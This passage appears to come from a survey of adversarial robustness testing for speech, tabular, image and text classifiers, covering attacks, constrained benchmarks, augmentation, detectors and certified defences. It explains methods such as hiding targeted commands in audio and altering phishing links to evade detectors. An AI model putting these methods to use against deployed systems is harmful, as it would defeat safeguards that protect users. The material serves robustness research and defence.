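General tools such as PGD run on speech without trouble, because a recording is a list of numbers (the waveform) and an attacker can adjust each one slightly. Choosing a suitable limit on the size of the adjustments is harder. Under a bound on amplitude, the attack tends to add a faint hiss evenly over the whole recording, including the pauses, where no other sound masks it. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) replaced that bound with a model of human hearing.

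The attack relies on frequency masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. It cuts the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, about an eighth of a second each, and calculates the energy at each frequency in each window. It then finds the loud peaks and draws a sloping curve on both sides of each one. Combining these curves with the faintest level people can hear in silence gives a masking threshold, and any added sound below it should be inaudible.

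Take a recording whose loudest component is a steady tone at 1,000 Hz. The method sets the loudest component of any recording to 96 decibels. Leaving out a minor smoothing step, the published formulas then give these limits for an added sound:

| Frequency of the added sound | Loudest level that stays hidden |
|---|---|
| 500 Hz | 6 dB |
| 1,100 Hz | 84 dB |
| 2,000 Hz | 59 dB |

A tone masks sounds much further above its own frequency than below it. At 500 Hz the tone masks almost nothing, so the limit there is the threshold of hearing in silence. The difference between 6 and 84 decibels is a ratio of more than 7,000 in amplitude. A single amplitude limit low enough to keep changes inaudible at 500 Hz would therefore exclude much larger changes at 1,100 Hz that nobody would hear, while a limit high enough to allow those changes would also allow a loud hum at 500 Hz.

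The attacker picks a sentence *y′* for the recogniser to write down. With *d* for the added sound, $p_d(k)$ for its level at frequency *k*, $\theta_x(k)$ for the masking threshold and *K* for the number of frequencies, the attack minimises

$$L(f(x+d),\, y') + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \max\{\,p_d(k) - \theta_x(k),\; 0\,\}$$

The first term is small when the recogniser produces the chosen sentence, and the second grows only where the added sound rises above the threshold. Minimising both from the start was difficult. Qin and colleagues therefore began with an ordinary amplitude-limited attack of 1,000 steps, then dropped the amplitude limit and spent 4,000 steps pushing the added sound below the threshold. In this stage they raised α when the attack still worked and lowered it when it failed.

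The attack produced the chosen sentence in all 1,000 recordings. In a listening test, people heard noise in 19% of the clean recordings, 23% of the masked ones and 66% of those from an earlier amplitude-limited attack. But when listeners could compare a masked recording with the original, they still picked out the original 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Like Qin and colleagues' attack, the one in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) uses a model of hearing, which it borrows from MP3 compression. A fuller model would also include temporal masking, which *Dompteur* (2021) describes as a sound hiding others of the same frequency that come close to it in time.

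When Qin and colleagues passed the masked recordings through simulated rooms with echoes, none of the attacks worked. In the terms of Pierazzi and colleagues, the attack met the plausibility condition but was not robust to preprocessing. A version optimised over many random rooms worked about half the time, but listeners heard noise in 83% of its recordings, compared with 6% of the clean ones in the same test. The attacks were tested only in simulation, without a real loudspeaker or microphone.

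For accidental noise, inaudibility is the wrong condition altogether. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) describes a test that adds noise at one-tenth of the power of the speech. Anyone would hear it, but the words stay the same, and the overall error rate of the recognisers hardly changes. Recent benchmarks try conditions closer to daily use. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) tests recognisers on British accents for financial voice assistants, and measures the word error rate, roughly the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken:

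| Condition | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Clean | 6.0% |
| Echo | 9.8% |
| Noise | 11.8% |
| Telephone line | 12.9% |
| Overlapping speech | 20.0% |
| Several problems together | 28.6% |

The models' performance declined at different rates, so results on clean recordings are a poor guide to which one to buy. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) adds emotional speech, background music and conversations among several people, and *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise* (2025) covers short spoken commands. Tests that make only small changes to each value in a waveform don't cover the same sentence spoken in a different accent.

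### Tables: columns with rules

Tabular data have constraints on what can change. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) describe three sources of these constraints in network traffic. Some columns accept only certain values, such as 0 and 1. Columns can also depend on each other; for example, some services run only over certain protocols. Finally, the attacker may be unable to control a column, such as the time a signal takes to travel to a server and back.

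Adding these rules to a test makes its failures more believable, but not necessarily rare. Sheatsley and colleagues tested an attack that obeys the rules, and it still caused misclassification more than 95% of the time, about as often as on images. When the attack could change only five randomly chosen columns, it succeeded about half the time.

Researchers agree less on how large a change to allow. Sheatsley and colleagues argue that measures of human perception are meaningless for data that people never look at, and they count changed columns instead. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loan application, where a person can easily spot an altered value. The benchmark runs five attacks on four models and eleven datasets and scores how well the changes escape notice. Altered records score better if they stay near the original, change few columns and fit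 the usual distribution of the data. Both positions are reasonable, and which one applies depends on whether someone will read the record.

The largest constrained test of this kind is TabularBench (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), which covers more than 200 models on five tasks. It uses the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), which combines an evolutionary search like the one in the first section with a gradient attack that penalises rule violations and repairs them where it can. TabularBench attacks only records that the model classifies correctly and that an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing links. If an altered record breaks a rule, the attack counts as failed.

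Suppose a phishing link has 60 characters, 40 of them in the host name (the part that identifies the website), and an attack may change either length by up to a quarter. A plain gradient attack might lengthen the host name to 50 and shorten the link to 45. TabularBench requires the host name to be no longer than the link, so this record fails. Lengthening the link to 50 satisfies the rule. Another rule requires a link that contains "http" to have at least one slash, so the attack can't set the number of slashes in such a link to zero.

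The models in the table below had standard training, and each range covers five network designs.

| Task | Columns | Rules | Accuracy, no attack (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 756 | 360 | 95.1–97.8 | 0.0–95.3 |
| Loan applications | 28 | 9 | 66.4–69.5 | 0.0–53.6 |
| Malware | 24,222 | 7 | 93.0–99.0 | 93.0–97.0 |
| Phishing links | 63 | 14 | 92.5–94.4 | 8.9–58.0 |
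| Survival in intensive care | 186 | 31 | 72.3–79.8 | 5.3–60.9 |

On phishing, the five designs are within two percentage points of each other without an attack, but almost 50 points apart under attack. Simonetto and colleagues call the malware models completely robust, but they also describe the malware dataset as the hardest to attack, so a stronger search than CAA might still find failures.

Simonetto and colleagues also ran attacks that ignored the rules. Among models with standard training, robust accuracy against these attacks had no relation to robust accuracy against attacks that followed the rules, so the unconstrained attacks were no help in choosing a model. After adversarial training with extra synthetic data, the two scores rose together for only three of the five model designs. These results are the most direct evidence that testing with the wrong perturbation set can mislead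 even when the aim is just to rank models.

Simonetto and colleagues chose *L*2 distance to limit the size of changes in TabularBench because nobody had compared the alternatives with human judgement. The benchmark also covers only tasks with two possible answers. Adversarial training improved robust accuracy for most models, though a few trained this way got nearly every record wrong. No method of generating synthetic training data was best in every comparison. The simplest, which mixes the columns of two records from the same class, was best in seven of 20.

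Newer tabular models have the same problem. TabPFN is a foundation model for tables that has already learned from many other datasets and can make predictions on a new one without the usual training. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports that TabPFN's second version and a rival, TabICL, both resist adversarial attacks poorly. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports better results for TabPFN. Across 49 datasets, it scored higher on average than XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, both on clean data and under eight kinds of disturbance, including poisoned data. These findings are compatible because a model can outperform a rival on one set of changes and still fail on another, so neither paper shows whether TabPFN is robust in general.

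### Images: fog, blur and compression

The small box suits images best, but even there it leaves out most of what happens to real pictures. Brightening every value in a 224 by 224 colour photograph of a dog by a tenth of the full range makes a change with an *L*2 length of about 39. The farthest corner of the box that Croce and Hein used for ImageNet is only 6.1 from the original picture. The brighter picture is therefore well outside the box, yet it still plainly shows a dog. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) notes that common corruptions keep the true label even when their numerical size is large.

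Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C in 2019 to test such changes. *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes its main set of 15 corruptions in four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost and fog) and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each corruption comes in five strengths, so one photograph yields 75 test pictures. The tester runs the model on all of them and averages the accuracy. The test is specific to its data, but it runs on any image classifier, whatever the architecture, because it needs only the model's labels and uses no search or gradients.

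ImageNet-C measures how well a model classifies images with typical fog, whereas PGD searches for the most damaging change to an image within a fixed limit per pixel. A model could do well on either test and badly on the other. Someone testing a car's camera probably cares more about fog, while someone testing a filter for banned images has to assume that people will search for the worst case.

The corruptions don't always preserve the label in practice. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the strongest level of ImageNet-C because it often hides the object.

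### Tests that encode a guess

Someone has to write each of these perturbation sets and may guess wrong. TextFooler swaps whole words, so it would never reveal that a spam filter fails when a zero replaces the letter "o". The masking attack looked complete until Qin and colleagues tested it with room echoes. In the phishing example, the length rule alone would accept a 50-character host name in a 50-character link, which is impossible if the link starts with "http://", because it would then need at least 57 characters.

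Guesses about which distortions to test also go out of date. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that blur, noise and compression were unfamiliar to models trained only on ImageNet's clean photographs. Today's models learn from huge collections of web images, where such damage is common. Scores on ImageNet-C have flattened out, and a high score may only show that the model has seen the test's distortions before. Models trained directly on ImageNet-C may also adapt to its particular corruptions, so another group created a second set of ten new ones.

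Li and colleagues built six stranger distortions, including mosaics made of other pictures, bent vertical lines and stickers that cover parts of the object. Among nine models trained on the same web data, scores on the new test had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, compared with about 10 on older benchmarks. But they had to give up realism to get this result. They suspect that models trained on web data have already seen every realistic corruption, so a new one has to be highly artificial. Their test measures how a model handles unfamiliar distortions. A test of the conditions cameras encounter would still need to include fog, even if models have already seen it in training.

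A good reply to the objection is that a box is also a guess. Whoever chooses the box assumes that the changes are small and independent, so it also leaves out the letter "o", the foggy street and the extra connection. Every test requires a choice of perturbation set, but in a domain-specific test that choice is at least expressed in terms that a linguist or a network engineer can dispute.

The more practical complaint is that domain-specific tests are slow to run and hard to build. In experiments by Dyrmishi and colleagues, TextFooler took 0.7 seconds per example, about five times as long as a cruder attack that misspells words. For botnet traffic, a constrained attack was eight times slower than PGD. For malware, editing real program files took 45 seconds per example, compared with 0.002 seconds for PGD, and the tester had to work in an isolated environment to avoid infecting the machine.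 A domain expert usually has to write the constraints, and developing a new problem-space attack takes a lot of trial and error.

Sheatsley and colleagues reduced this labour by learning most of the rules from data. If two values never occur together in the training records, their algorithm forbids the combination. They admit that this can forbid traffic that the protocol allows but the dataset lacks, and an attacker could send that traffic. New data can reveal such a rule, because a genuine record will eventually break it. A missing rule is harder to notice because genuine records obey it anyway.

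## The case for building domain knowledge into the defence

Knowledge of the data can go into the defence as well as the test. Adversarial training prepares a model for the changes in one perturbation set, so a model hardened against small pixel changes may still fail in fog. Supporters of domain-specific defences want to use facts that hold under many kinds of change. For example, a dog in fog is still a dog, and a stop sign covered in stickers still has eight sides. An attacker who knows about the defence will look for inputs that fit these facts but still fool the model, so the strength of the defence depends largely on how hard the facts are to fake.

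### Training on altered copies

Data augmentation trains a model on altered copies of its examples, with the original labels. The alterations are random, so the trainer avoids the computation needed to search for the worst one, but has to know which alterations keep the label correct.

A speech recogniser usually works from a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time running across and frequency running up. *SpecAugment* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2019) trains recognisers on spectrograms with parts hidden. A time mask hides a run of time steps, as a slammed door might, and a frequency mask hides a band of frequencies, as a bad microphone might. The stronger of the paper's two policies for LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks, uses two masks of each kind. Each time mask covers up to 100 steps, and each frequency mask covers up to 27 of the 80 frequency channels. The hidden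 parts are filled with the average value.

The word error rate of Park and colleagues' largest network fell from 12.5% to 6.8% on the harder of LibriSpeech's two test sets. In a smaller network with a milder policy, removing either kind of mask raised the error from 10.0% to about 11%, whereas removing a third alteration, which stretches and squeezes time, raised it only to 10.1%. Because parts of every example were hidden, the networks fitted even their training data poorly, so Park and colleagues made them larger and trained them for longer, about 24 days for the largest. They didn't test the recognisers against an attacker.

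For images, Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, wanted more variety without ruining the picture. Their method works as follows:

1. Make three altered copies of a picture, each with a random chain of one to three operations, such as rotating it, shifting it or reducing the number of colour levels.
2. Blend the three copies with random weights.
3. Blend the result with the original picture, again with a random weight.
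4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 to get a second blended picture.
5. Train the network to classify the original correctly and to give similar probabilities for the original and both blends.

With $p_0$ for the network's probabilities on the original and $p_1$ and $p_2$ for those on the blends, the training loss is

$$L(p_0, y) + \lambda\, \mathrm{JS}(p_0;\, p_1;\, p_2)$$

JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far the three sets of probabilities are from their average. It is zero when they agree.

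Hendrycks and colleagues left out of AugMix every operation that overlaps with the corruptions in ImageNet-C, so the network was not trained on the fog and blur used in the test. Its corruption error still fell from 80.6 to 68.4, on a scale where AlexNet, an older network, scores 100. Its error on clean pictures also fell slightly, from 23.9% to 22.4%. On a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, the average error of four convolutional networks was 29.0% with standard training, 27.2% with adversarial training and 12.5% with AugMix. Adversarial training, which builds resistance to small pixel changes, therefore helped little against corruptions such as fog and blur.

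For one of the four networks, random chains of operations alone cut the error from 26.9% to 17.0%. Blending the chains cut it to 13.1%, and adding the agreement term lowered it to 11.2%.

An augmentation can do harm when it doesn't suit the data. For example, mirroring a photograph of a dog still gives a picture of a dog, but the same operation on a spectrogram reverses the speech in time. Even within images, Hendrycks and colleagues show that changing the colours can turn a picture of one kind of bird into a picture of another, so the network learns from a wrong label.

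Sometimes an idea carries over if someone adapts it. SpecAugment's masks come from Cutout, an image method that hides a square of the picture. Cutout didn't help against corruptions in the AugMix experiments, where the average error rose from 29.0% to 30.2%. The SpecAugment and AugMix experiments measure different things, though, because Park and colleagues tested SpecAugment on ordinary recordings. Moving SpecAugment to a different group of speakers gave mixed results. *Data augmentation using prosody and false starts to recognize non-native children's speech* (2020) applied a policy that had worked on audiobooks to recordings of children speaking a second language. Doubling the training data this way reduced errors, but quadrupling it gave worse results. Altering prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech, kept helping as the amount of data grew.

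More detailed knowledge isn't always better, though. *SpecAugment on Large Scale Datasets* (2019) reports larger gains from the simple masks than from older, more sophisticated augmentation methods.

### Checking half a recording against the whole

Augmentation changes the model, but a defender can also look for signs of an attack without changing it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, proposed transcribing the first half of a recording separately. Their detector flags the recording if this transcript differs too much from the corresponding part of the full transcript.

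The recogniser transcribed one clean recording as "then good bye said the rats and they went home", and its first half as "then good bye said the raps", with only one wrong word. It transcribed an attacked recording as "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", but its first half as "he goes cancer". The attacker had tuned the added sound to work on the whole recording, and it stopped working when the recording was cut.

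Yang and colleagues measured the detector by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked recording looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 0.5, while the detector scored 0.930 on LibriSpeech and 0.936 on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings. It needed no retraining, only one more transcription of part of each recording.

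They also tried defences borrowed from work on images, including rounding the amplitudes, smoothing the waveform and lowering the sampling rate. These reduced the damage from ordinary attacks, but attacks that took the defences into account succeeded on 90% to 100% of recordings. *WaveGuard* (2021) reports somewhat better results for such transformations. Under some types of attack, most of them recovered the original transcript with few errors.

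The consistency check did better at first. Yang and colleagues tried an attack that optimised the whole recording and its first half together. When the detector also cut at the halfway point, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.64, depending on how they compared the transcripts. They then cut at a random point between 20% and 80% of the way through. Using word errors to compare the transcripts, they got an AUC of 0.889 against an attacker who had prepared for one cut and 0.785 against one who had prepared for three.

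Tramèr and colleagues included this detector among their thirteen defences and doubted the original tests, because an attacker allowed to add as much noise as necessary should have succeeded every time, if only by drowning out the speech. Their own attack tried to make the recogniser transcribe the full recording as a chosen sentence, and the first quarter, half and three-quarters of the recording as the matching beginnings of that sentence. It kept the chosen sentence as the target throughout because the recogniser's output changes during the attack, and matching that output instead would set the two goals against each other.

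The attack produced the chosen sentence and fooled the random-cut detector every time. The detector raised the median size of the largest change to any audio sample by about 12%, from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536 levels. Yang and colleagues had used a real property of speech, but an attacker could write the same property into the loss and satisfy it with ordinary gradient descent.

### Rules about road signs

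A check might be harder to satisfy if it used separate models to detect different things. In *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) built KEMLP, a system of this kind for road signs. It combines a main classifier with detectors for colours, shapes and contents, and connects their outputs with logical rules.

There are two kinds of rule. A preventative rule states what must be true of a sign, such as "a stop sign is an octagon". A permissive rule states what is enough to identify one, such as "a sign with the word STOP on it is a stop sign". KEMLP gives each rule a weight, which it learns from data. For a yes-or-no question such as "is this a stop sign?", the probability of an answer *o* is

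$$P(o) \propto \exp\Big( b_o + w_*[o = s_*] + \sum_i w_i\,[s_i \Rightarrow o] + \sum_j w_j\,[o \Rightarrow s_j] \Big)$$

$s_*$ is the main classifier's answer, $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the outputs of the detectors in permissive and preventative rules, the *w*'s are weights, and $b_o$ is the initial bias toward each answer. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. An "if" rule counts as true whenever its condition is false, so the answer "not a stop sign" always satisfies the octagon rule.

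Suppose an attacker alters a rectangular speed-limit sign, and the main classifier calls it a stop sign. The octagon detector finds no octagon. The main classifier has weight 1 and the octagon rule has weight 2, with no starting preference for either answer. "Stop sign" gets 1 point for agreeing with the main classifier and none from the rule, because stop signs are octagonal. "Not a stop sign" gets no points from the classifier and 2 from the rule. The probability of a stop sign is then $e^1/(e^1+e^2)$, or 27%, so the system rejects the classifier's wrong answer.

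The octagon detector can also overturn a correct answer. If snow hides one edge of a real stop sign, the main classifier may still recognise the sign while the detector misses the octagon. KEMLP then receives the same two outputs as before and again gives "stop sign" a probability of 27%. A second detector, for the word STOP, can correct this error. If it finds the word and its permissive rule has weight 1.5, "stop sign" has 2.5 points against 2 and wins with a probability of 62%. On the altered speed-limit sign, this detector would find nothing, and its rule would favour neither answer.

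Gürel and colleagues tested KEMLP on 12 types of sign. The table gives the percentage accuracy of an ordinary convolutional classifier and of KEMLP with that classifier inside it. The attack on stop signs simulates physical changes such as stickers. The last three rows use all 12 sign types.

| Test | Classifier alone | With KEMLP |
|---|---|---|
| Physical attack on stop signs | 5.0 | 87.5 |
| No attack | 99.4 | 98.3 |
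| Pixel changes of up to 8 levels | 43.1 | 71.8 |
| Ordinary fog | 76.2 | 78.1 |

KEMLP also helped models that already had a defence. A classifier trained on pictures with small patches altered by an attack scored 90% on the physical attack without KEMLP and 100% with it. All the accuracies in that experiment are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test set of only about 40 pictures.

A more serious weakness is that the white-box attacks in these tables used only the main classifier's gradients. Gürel and colleagues also trained copies of the whole pipeline and attacked those, as an attacker without access to its weights might. But they didn't run a white-box attack on the classifier and detectors together, which is the test one would most like to see after what happened to the speech detector.

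Their theory has a similar gap. Suppose there are *n* permissive and *n* preventative detectors, that each is right with probability α when it should settle the question, and that each wrongly argues against the true answer with probability ε. If the main classifier is always right on clean inputs and always wrong on attacked ones, and the two answers are equally common, KEMLP's accuracy over both kinds of input is at least

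$$1 - \exp\big(-2n(\alpha - \epsilon)^2\big)$$

With α at 0.8 and ε at 0.3, the guarantee is 92% with five detectors of each kind and 99% with ten. The proof assumes that, given the true answer, the detectors err independently on both clean and attacked inputs. But heavy snow could hide both the octagon and the word STOP, and an attacker would try to fool several detectors at once. Experts must also write the rules for each application, and Gürel and colleagues doubt that there is a universal way to do it.

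### Proofs for blur, brightness and rotation

A certificate would settle whether the attack was strong enough, but randomised smoothing certifies only a small ball around each input, which excludes most changes in lighting or camera angle. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) reports that random brightness changes of up to 40% cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%.

TSS, short for transformation-specific smoothing, adds randomness to the setting of a transformation. For brightness, it makes many copies of a picture, adds one random number to all the pixels in each copy, and takes the classifier's most common answer. If the random numbers have standard deviation τ and the top answer has probability *p*, the certificate covers every brightness change smaller than

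$$\tau\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

This is the formula for randomised smoothing with brightness in place of *L*2 distance. With τ at 0.2 of the full brightness range and *p* at 0.9, it covers changes of up to 0.26 of that range. A change of that size on a 224 by 224 colour picture has an *L*2 length of about 99, whereas ordinary smoothing with σ at 0.5 and the same *p* certifies a length of only 0.64.

The brightness certificate reaches so much further because it covers much less. Every pixel has to move by the same amount, so it gives no protection against an attacker who changes a single pixel. In general, if *S* lies inside a larger set *S′*, then

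$$\max_{d \in S} L(f(x+d),\, y) \;\le\; \max_{d \in S'} L(f(x+d),\, y)$$

A proof of robustness may succeed on a narrow set of changes where it would fail on a wider set containing them, because removing changes can't make the worst case worse. In practice, randomly varying the brightness also leaves the shapes in a picture visible, whereas enough independent noise in each pixel to cover the same distance would hide them.

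Knowing more about a transformation can extend the guarantee further. Blur is easy to handle because its amounts add up: if they are measured by the square of the blur's radius, blurring by 2 and then by 3 is the same as blurring by 5. Nobody can blur a picture by a negative amount, so Li and colleagues can draw the random blur from an exponential distribution, which has only positive values. With standard deviation *s*, the certified amount is then

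$$s\,\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

For *s* = 1 and *p* = 0.9, this is 1.61, compared with 1.28 for normal noise with the same spread. For *p* = 0.99, the figures are 3.91 and 2.33. The comparison assumes that the classifier performs equally well under both kinds of noise.

Rotation takes more work because a computer fills in the pixels of a rotated picture by averaging neighbouring ones, so two turns of 15 degrees don't give quite the same picture as one of 30. TSS therefore samples many angles from the range to be covered and certifies a small *L*2 ball around the picture rotated to each angle. It then proves that the picture at every angle in between falls inside one of these balls. On ImageNet, this gave a certified accuracy of 30.4% for all rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. Li and colleagues know of no earlier method that certified a useful share of ImageNet against such transformations.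 Still, almost 70% of the pictures were either misclassified or not certified, and the guarantee doesn't cover rotations of more than 30 degrees.

### Proofs for synonyms

Word substitutions allow a different kind of proof because the perturbation set is finite, though it can still be too large to test exhaustively. A sentence with 20 replaceable words and four substitutes for each has 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion.

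*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) deals with this problem by calculating with intervals, which cover all the versions at once. For example, a toy classifier might add up a score for each word and call a review negative if the total is below zero. Suppose that "contrived" and its substitutes score between −2.0 and −0.8, "totally" and its substitutes between −0.3 and 0.2, and "estranged" and its substitutes between −1.0 and −0.1. The highest possible total is −0.8 + 0.2 − 0.1, or −0.7, so every combination gives a negative review.

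In a neural network, the same calculation passes a lowest and a highest value through each layer. The intervals tend to widen from layer to layer and to include combinations of values that no real sentence could produce, so the proof can fail even when the model is robust. Certified training includes the worst value from the final interval in the loss, which pushes the network towards weights for which the proof succeeds.

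*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) swaps words at random for synonyms, runs the classifier on many versions of the text and takes the most common answer, which avoids calculating through the network. An attacker who replaces a few words changes which versions the method is likely to draw, but many of the same versions remain possible. If the two sets of random versions have 90% of their probability in common, the share of votes for any answer can differ by at most 10 percentage points, so an answer with 65% of the votes keeps a majority of at least 55%. The method needs only the model's outputs, and Ye and colleagues present it as the first to give useful certificates for a model as large as BERT.

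Random testing will usually miss damaging word substitutions. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) measured how often models kept their answer under random substitutions. For 90.66% of the sets of substitutions it examined, the probability of keeping the answer was above 0.9. Damaging substitutions still existed in almost every set, but they made up a very small share of the possible versions. Taking a vote across many versions of a text helps because the harmless versions can outnumber the damaging ones.

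These proofs cover only the listed synonyms, so they give no protection against misspellings. A bad entry in the list, such as "girl" for "kid", can also make the certificate guarantee a mistake, because the swap may change the correct answer while the model provably gives the same answer as before.

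## The case for a shared core with domain modules

TextFooler, the constrained attacks on botnet records and the attacks on Android malware follow much the same procedure. They try a change, check that the result is still a valid input, run the model on it, and keep the changes that bring the model closer to an error. Only the changes and the checks depend on the data. Supporters of a middle design would write the common procedure once, as a shared core, and put each domain's permitted changes and validity rules in a module. A linguist could then improve the synonym list without touching the search, and a better search would immediately be available for text, tables and program files.

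The design also makes results easier to interpret. If two teams attack the same spam filter with different synonyms, search methods and code, nobody can tell which difference explains the gap between their scores. With a shared core, a tester can change one part and hold the others fixed.

### One loop for a traffic record and a sentence

The core can be quite short. In this version, *x* is the original input, *y* is its correct label, *k* is the number of candidates kept after each step, and capital letters mark the functions that the module supplies:

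```
 1  frontier = [x]
 2  repeat max_steps times:
 3      candidates = []
 4      for z in frontier:
 5          for edit in EDITS(z):
 6              new = REPAIR(edit(z))
 7              if VALID(new, x):
 8                  add new to candidates
 9      run the model on each candidate and score its answer against y
10      if any answer is wrong: return that candidate
11      frontier = the k candidates with the best scores
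12  return "no failure found"
```

Take the botnet record with 10 connections, 120 bytes per connection and 1,200 bytes in total. The module offers three edits: add a connection, remove a connection, or add 10 bytes to every connection. REPAIR recalculates the total from the other two columns. VALID rejects any record with fewer than ten connections, because the botnet needs them all. Suppose that *k* is 1 and that the detector gives the original record a 0.90 probability of being botnet traffic. With invented probabilities for the rest, the loop runs like this:

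| Step | Edit | Record after repair | Valid | Botnet probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add a connection | 11, 120, 1,320 | Yes | 0.70 |
| 1 | Remove a connection | 9, 120, 1,080 | No | Not run |
| 1 | Add 10 bytes to each | 10, 130, 1,300 | Yes | 0.80 |
| 2 | Add a connection | 12, 120, 1,440 | Yes | 0.55 |
| 2 | Remove a connection | 10, 120, 1,200 | Yes | 0.90 |
| 2 | Add 10 bytes to each | 11, 130, 1,430 | Yes | 0.45 |

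The last record falls below 0.5, so the detector calls it normal traffic and the loop returns it.

For a sentence, EDITS swaps a word for a near-synonym, REPAIR restores the capital letters, and VALID rejects swaps that change the part of speech or alter the meaning too much. *TextAttack* gives the example "Perfect performance by the actor", which a BERT classifier labelled positive with 99% confidence. If the module offers "spotless" and "perfectly" as substitutes for "perfect", VALID rejects "perfectly" because it is an adverb. The classifier labels "Spotless performance by the actor" negative with a confidence that rounds to 100%, and the loop stops after one step. Lines 5, 6 and 7 call different functions for the two inputs, and the other nine lines are identical.

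### Sixteen attacks from one set of parts

TextAttack also makes the search replaceable. Its transformation corresponds to EDITS and its constraints correspond to VALID. Its goal function scores the answers and determines what counts as success, and its search method is the loop. For TextFooler, the goal is a wrong label, the transformation replaces words with synonyms, the constraints are its checks, and its word ranking guides the search.

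Published text attacks share many of these parts. Of the 16 that come with TextAttack, eight use the same kind of greedy search and six use the same near-synonym transformation. A researcher can apply TextFooler to a translation system by changing only the goal function, for example to one that is met when the new translation shares no words with the original. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses an extended version of the same four-part scheme to classify attacks that alter individual words or characters.

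Shared code also lets every attack that uses it benefit from an improvement. TextAttack stores the model's output for each text it has tried, so no search queries the model twice for the same text. This alone made one genetic attack five times faster. TextAttack also keeps the original text alongside the tokens the model splits it into. Some attack programs that didn't do this replaced part of "aren't" with a whole word, producing "aren'too".

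With every attack in one place, a tester can train a model against one attack and measure its resistance to the others. The TextAttack team did this with a recurrent network that classifies short texts as positive or negative. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Test | Standard training | Trained against TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 77.3 | 61.9 |
| TextFooler | 2.2 | 29.6 |
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 23.5 | 40.1 |
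| HotFlip (gradient-guided word swaps) | 64.6 | 55.8 |

The training helped against misspellings it didn't include, but the model performed worse on ordinary text and against HotFlip. A comparison like this is much harder to trust when every attack has its own code and test data.

Adapting an attack to a shared framework can also change the attack. One attack originally used a separate synonym list for each of three datasets. TextAttack merges the lists because it can't supply one for every dataset a user might bring, and the merged list gives the attack more substitutes to choose from. The attack's reported success rate against BERT on a sentence-inference task was 78.9% in the original work and 91.8% in TextAttack, although the two tests also used different trained models.

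### URET: the same search for mortgages, domain names and malware

TextAttack covers only text. Eykholt, Lee and colleagues (2023) extended the design in *URET*, the Universal Robustness Evaluation Toolkit, to any type of input for which someone can write transformations. They describe the search as a walk through a graph, where every possible input is a point and every permitted transformation is a line from one point to another. For example, the domain name lfjx.com has lines to lajx.com, lfjz.com and many others.

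The user can have URET explore this graph by trying every available edit, as the loop above does, or save time by ranking edits without trying them. The ranking can use each edit's average effect on a sample of inputs, or a model trained to predict which edit will help. URET has ready-made transformations for numbers, categories and text, and the user selects them in a configuration file. For columns that depend on each other, the user adds a dependency function. In Eykholt and colleagues' example, the third number in a record must be the sum of the first two, so the function adds them after each edit and overwrites the third. The rule for the botnet record requires multiplication instead.

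They tested URET on three tasks:

| Task | Permitted changes | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject a mortgage | Up to two changes, in seven columns of categories | 58–100% across five models |
| Detect domain names generated by malware | Up to three characters added, removed or replaced | 85% |
| Detect malicious program files | Up to three edits, such as renaming a section | 38 of 93 files |

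The mortgage and domain-name figures come from the search that tries every edit. This search needs only the model's outputs, so it also ran on a decision tree and a random forest. Random edits to domain names succeeded only 23% of the time, so the search raised the success rate considerably.

A shared core still requires domain work. For malware, Eykholt and colleagues had to program a new set of six edits that leave a file working. They also concede that specialised tools may find adversarial text more efficiently. The mortgage test shows how much depends on whoever sets up the module. Its seven columns included the applicant's age, gender and race. A record with a different race is valid, but it describes a different applicant, so the failures may reveal discrimination as much as an opportunity for fraud.

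URET can also use a general attack to guide its search. For domain names, Eykholt and colleagues ran PGD on the classifier's 20 numerical features and then searched for real names whose features changed in the same way. Success dropped from 85% to 56%, and the time per name rose from 0.36 to 22.8 seconds. They suspect that some of PGD's targets matched no possible domain name. Training on altered names also worked better than training on PGD's feature lists. The original classifier correctly classified 19% of the names that URET had altered. Training on PGD's feature lists raised this to 29% but cut ordinary accuracy from 92% to 82%, while training on altered names raised it to 45% with no such loss.

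Counterfit, a toolkit from Microsoft, shares less. It puts one command line in front of ART, TextAttack and a third library, so the user doesn't have to learn each one. But a user can't add a rule that links two columns, because neither ART nor TextAttack accepts such rules. Domain rules have an effect only if the search itself applies them.

### Repairing a record or penalising it

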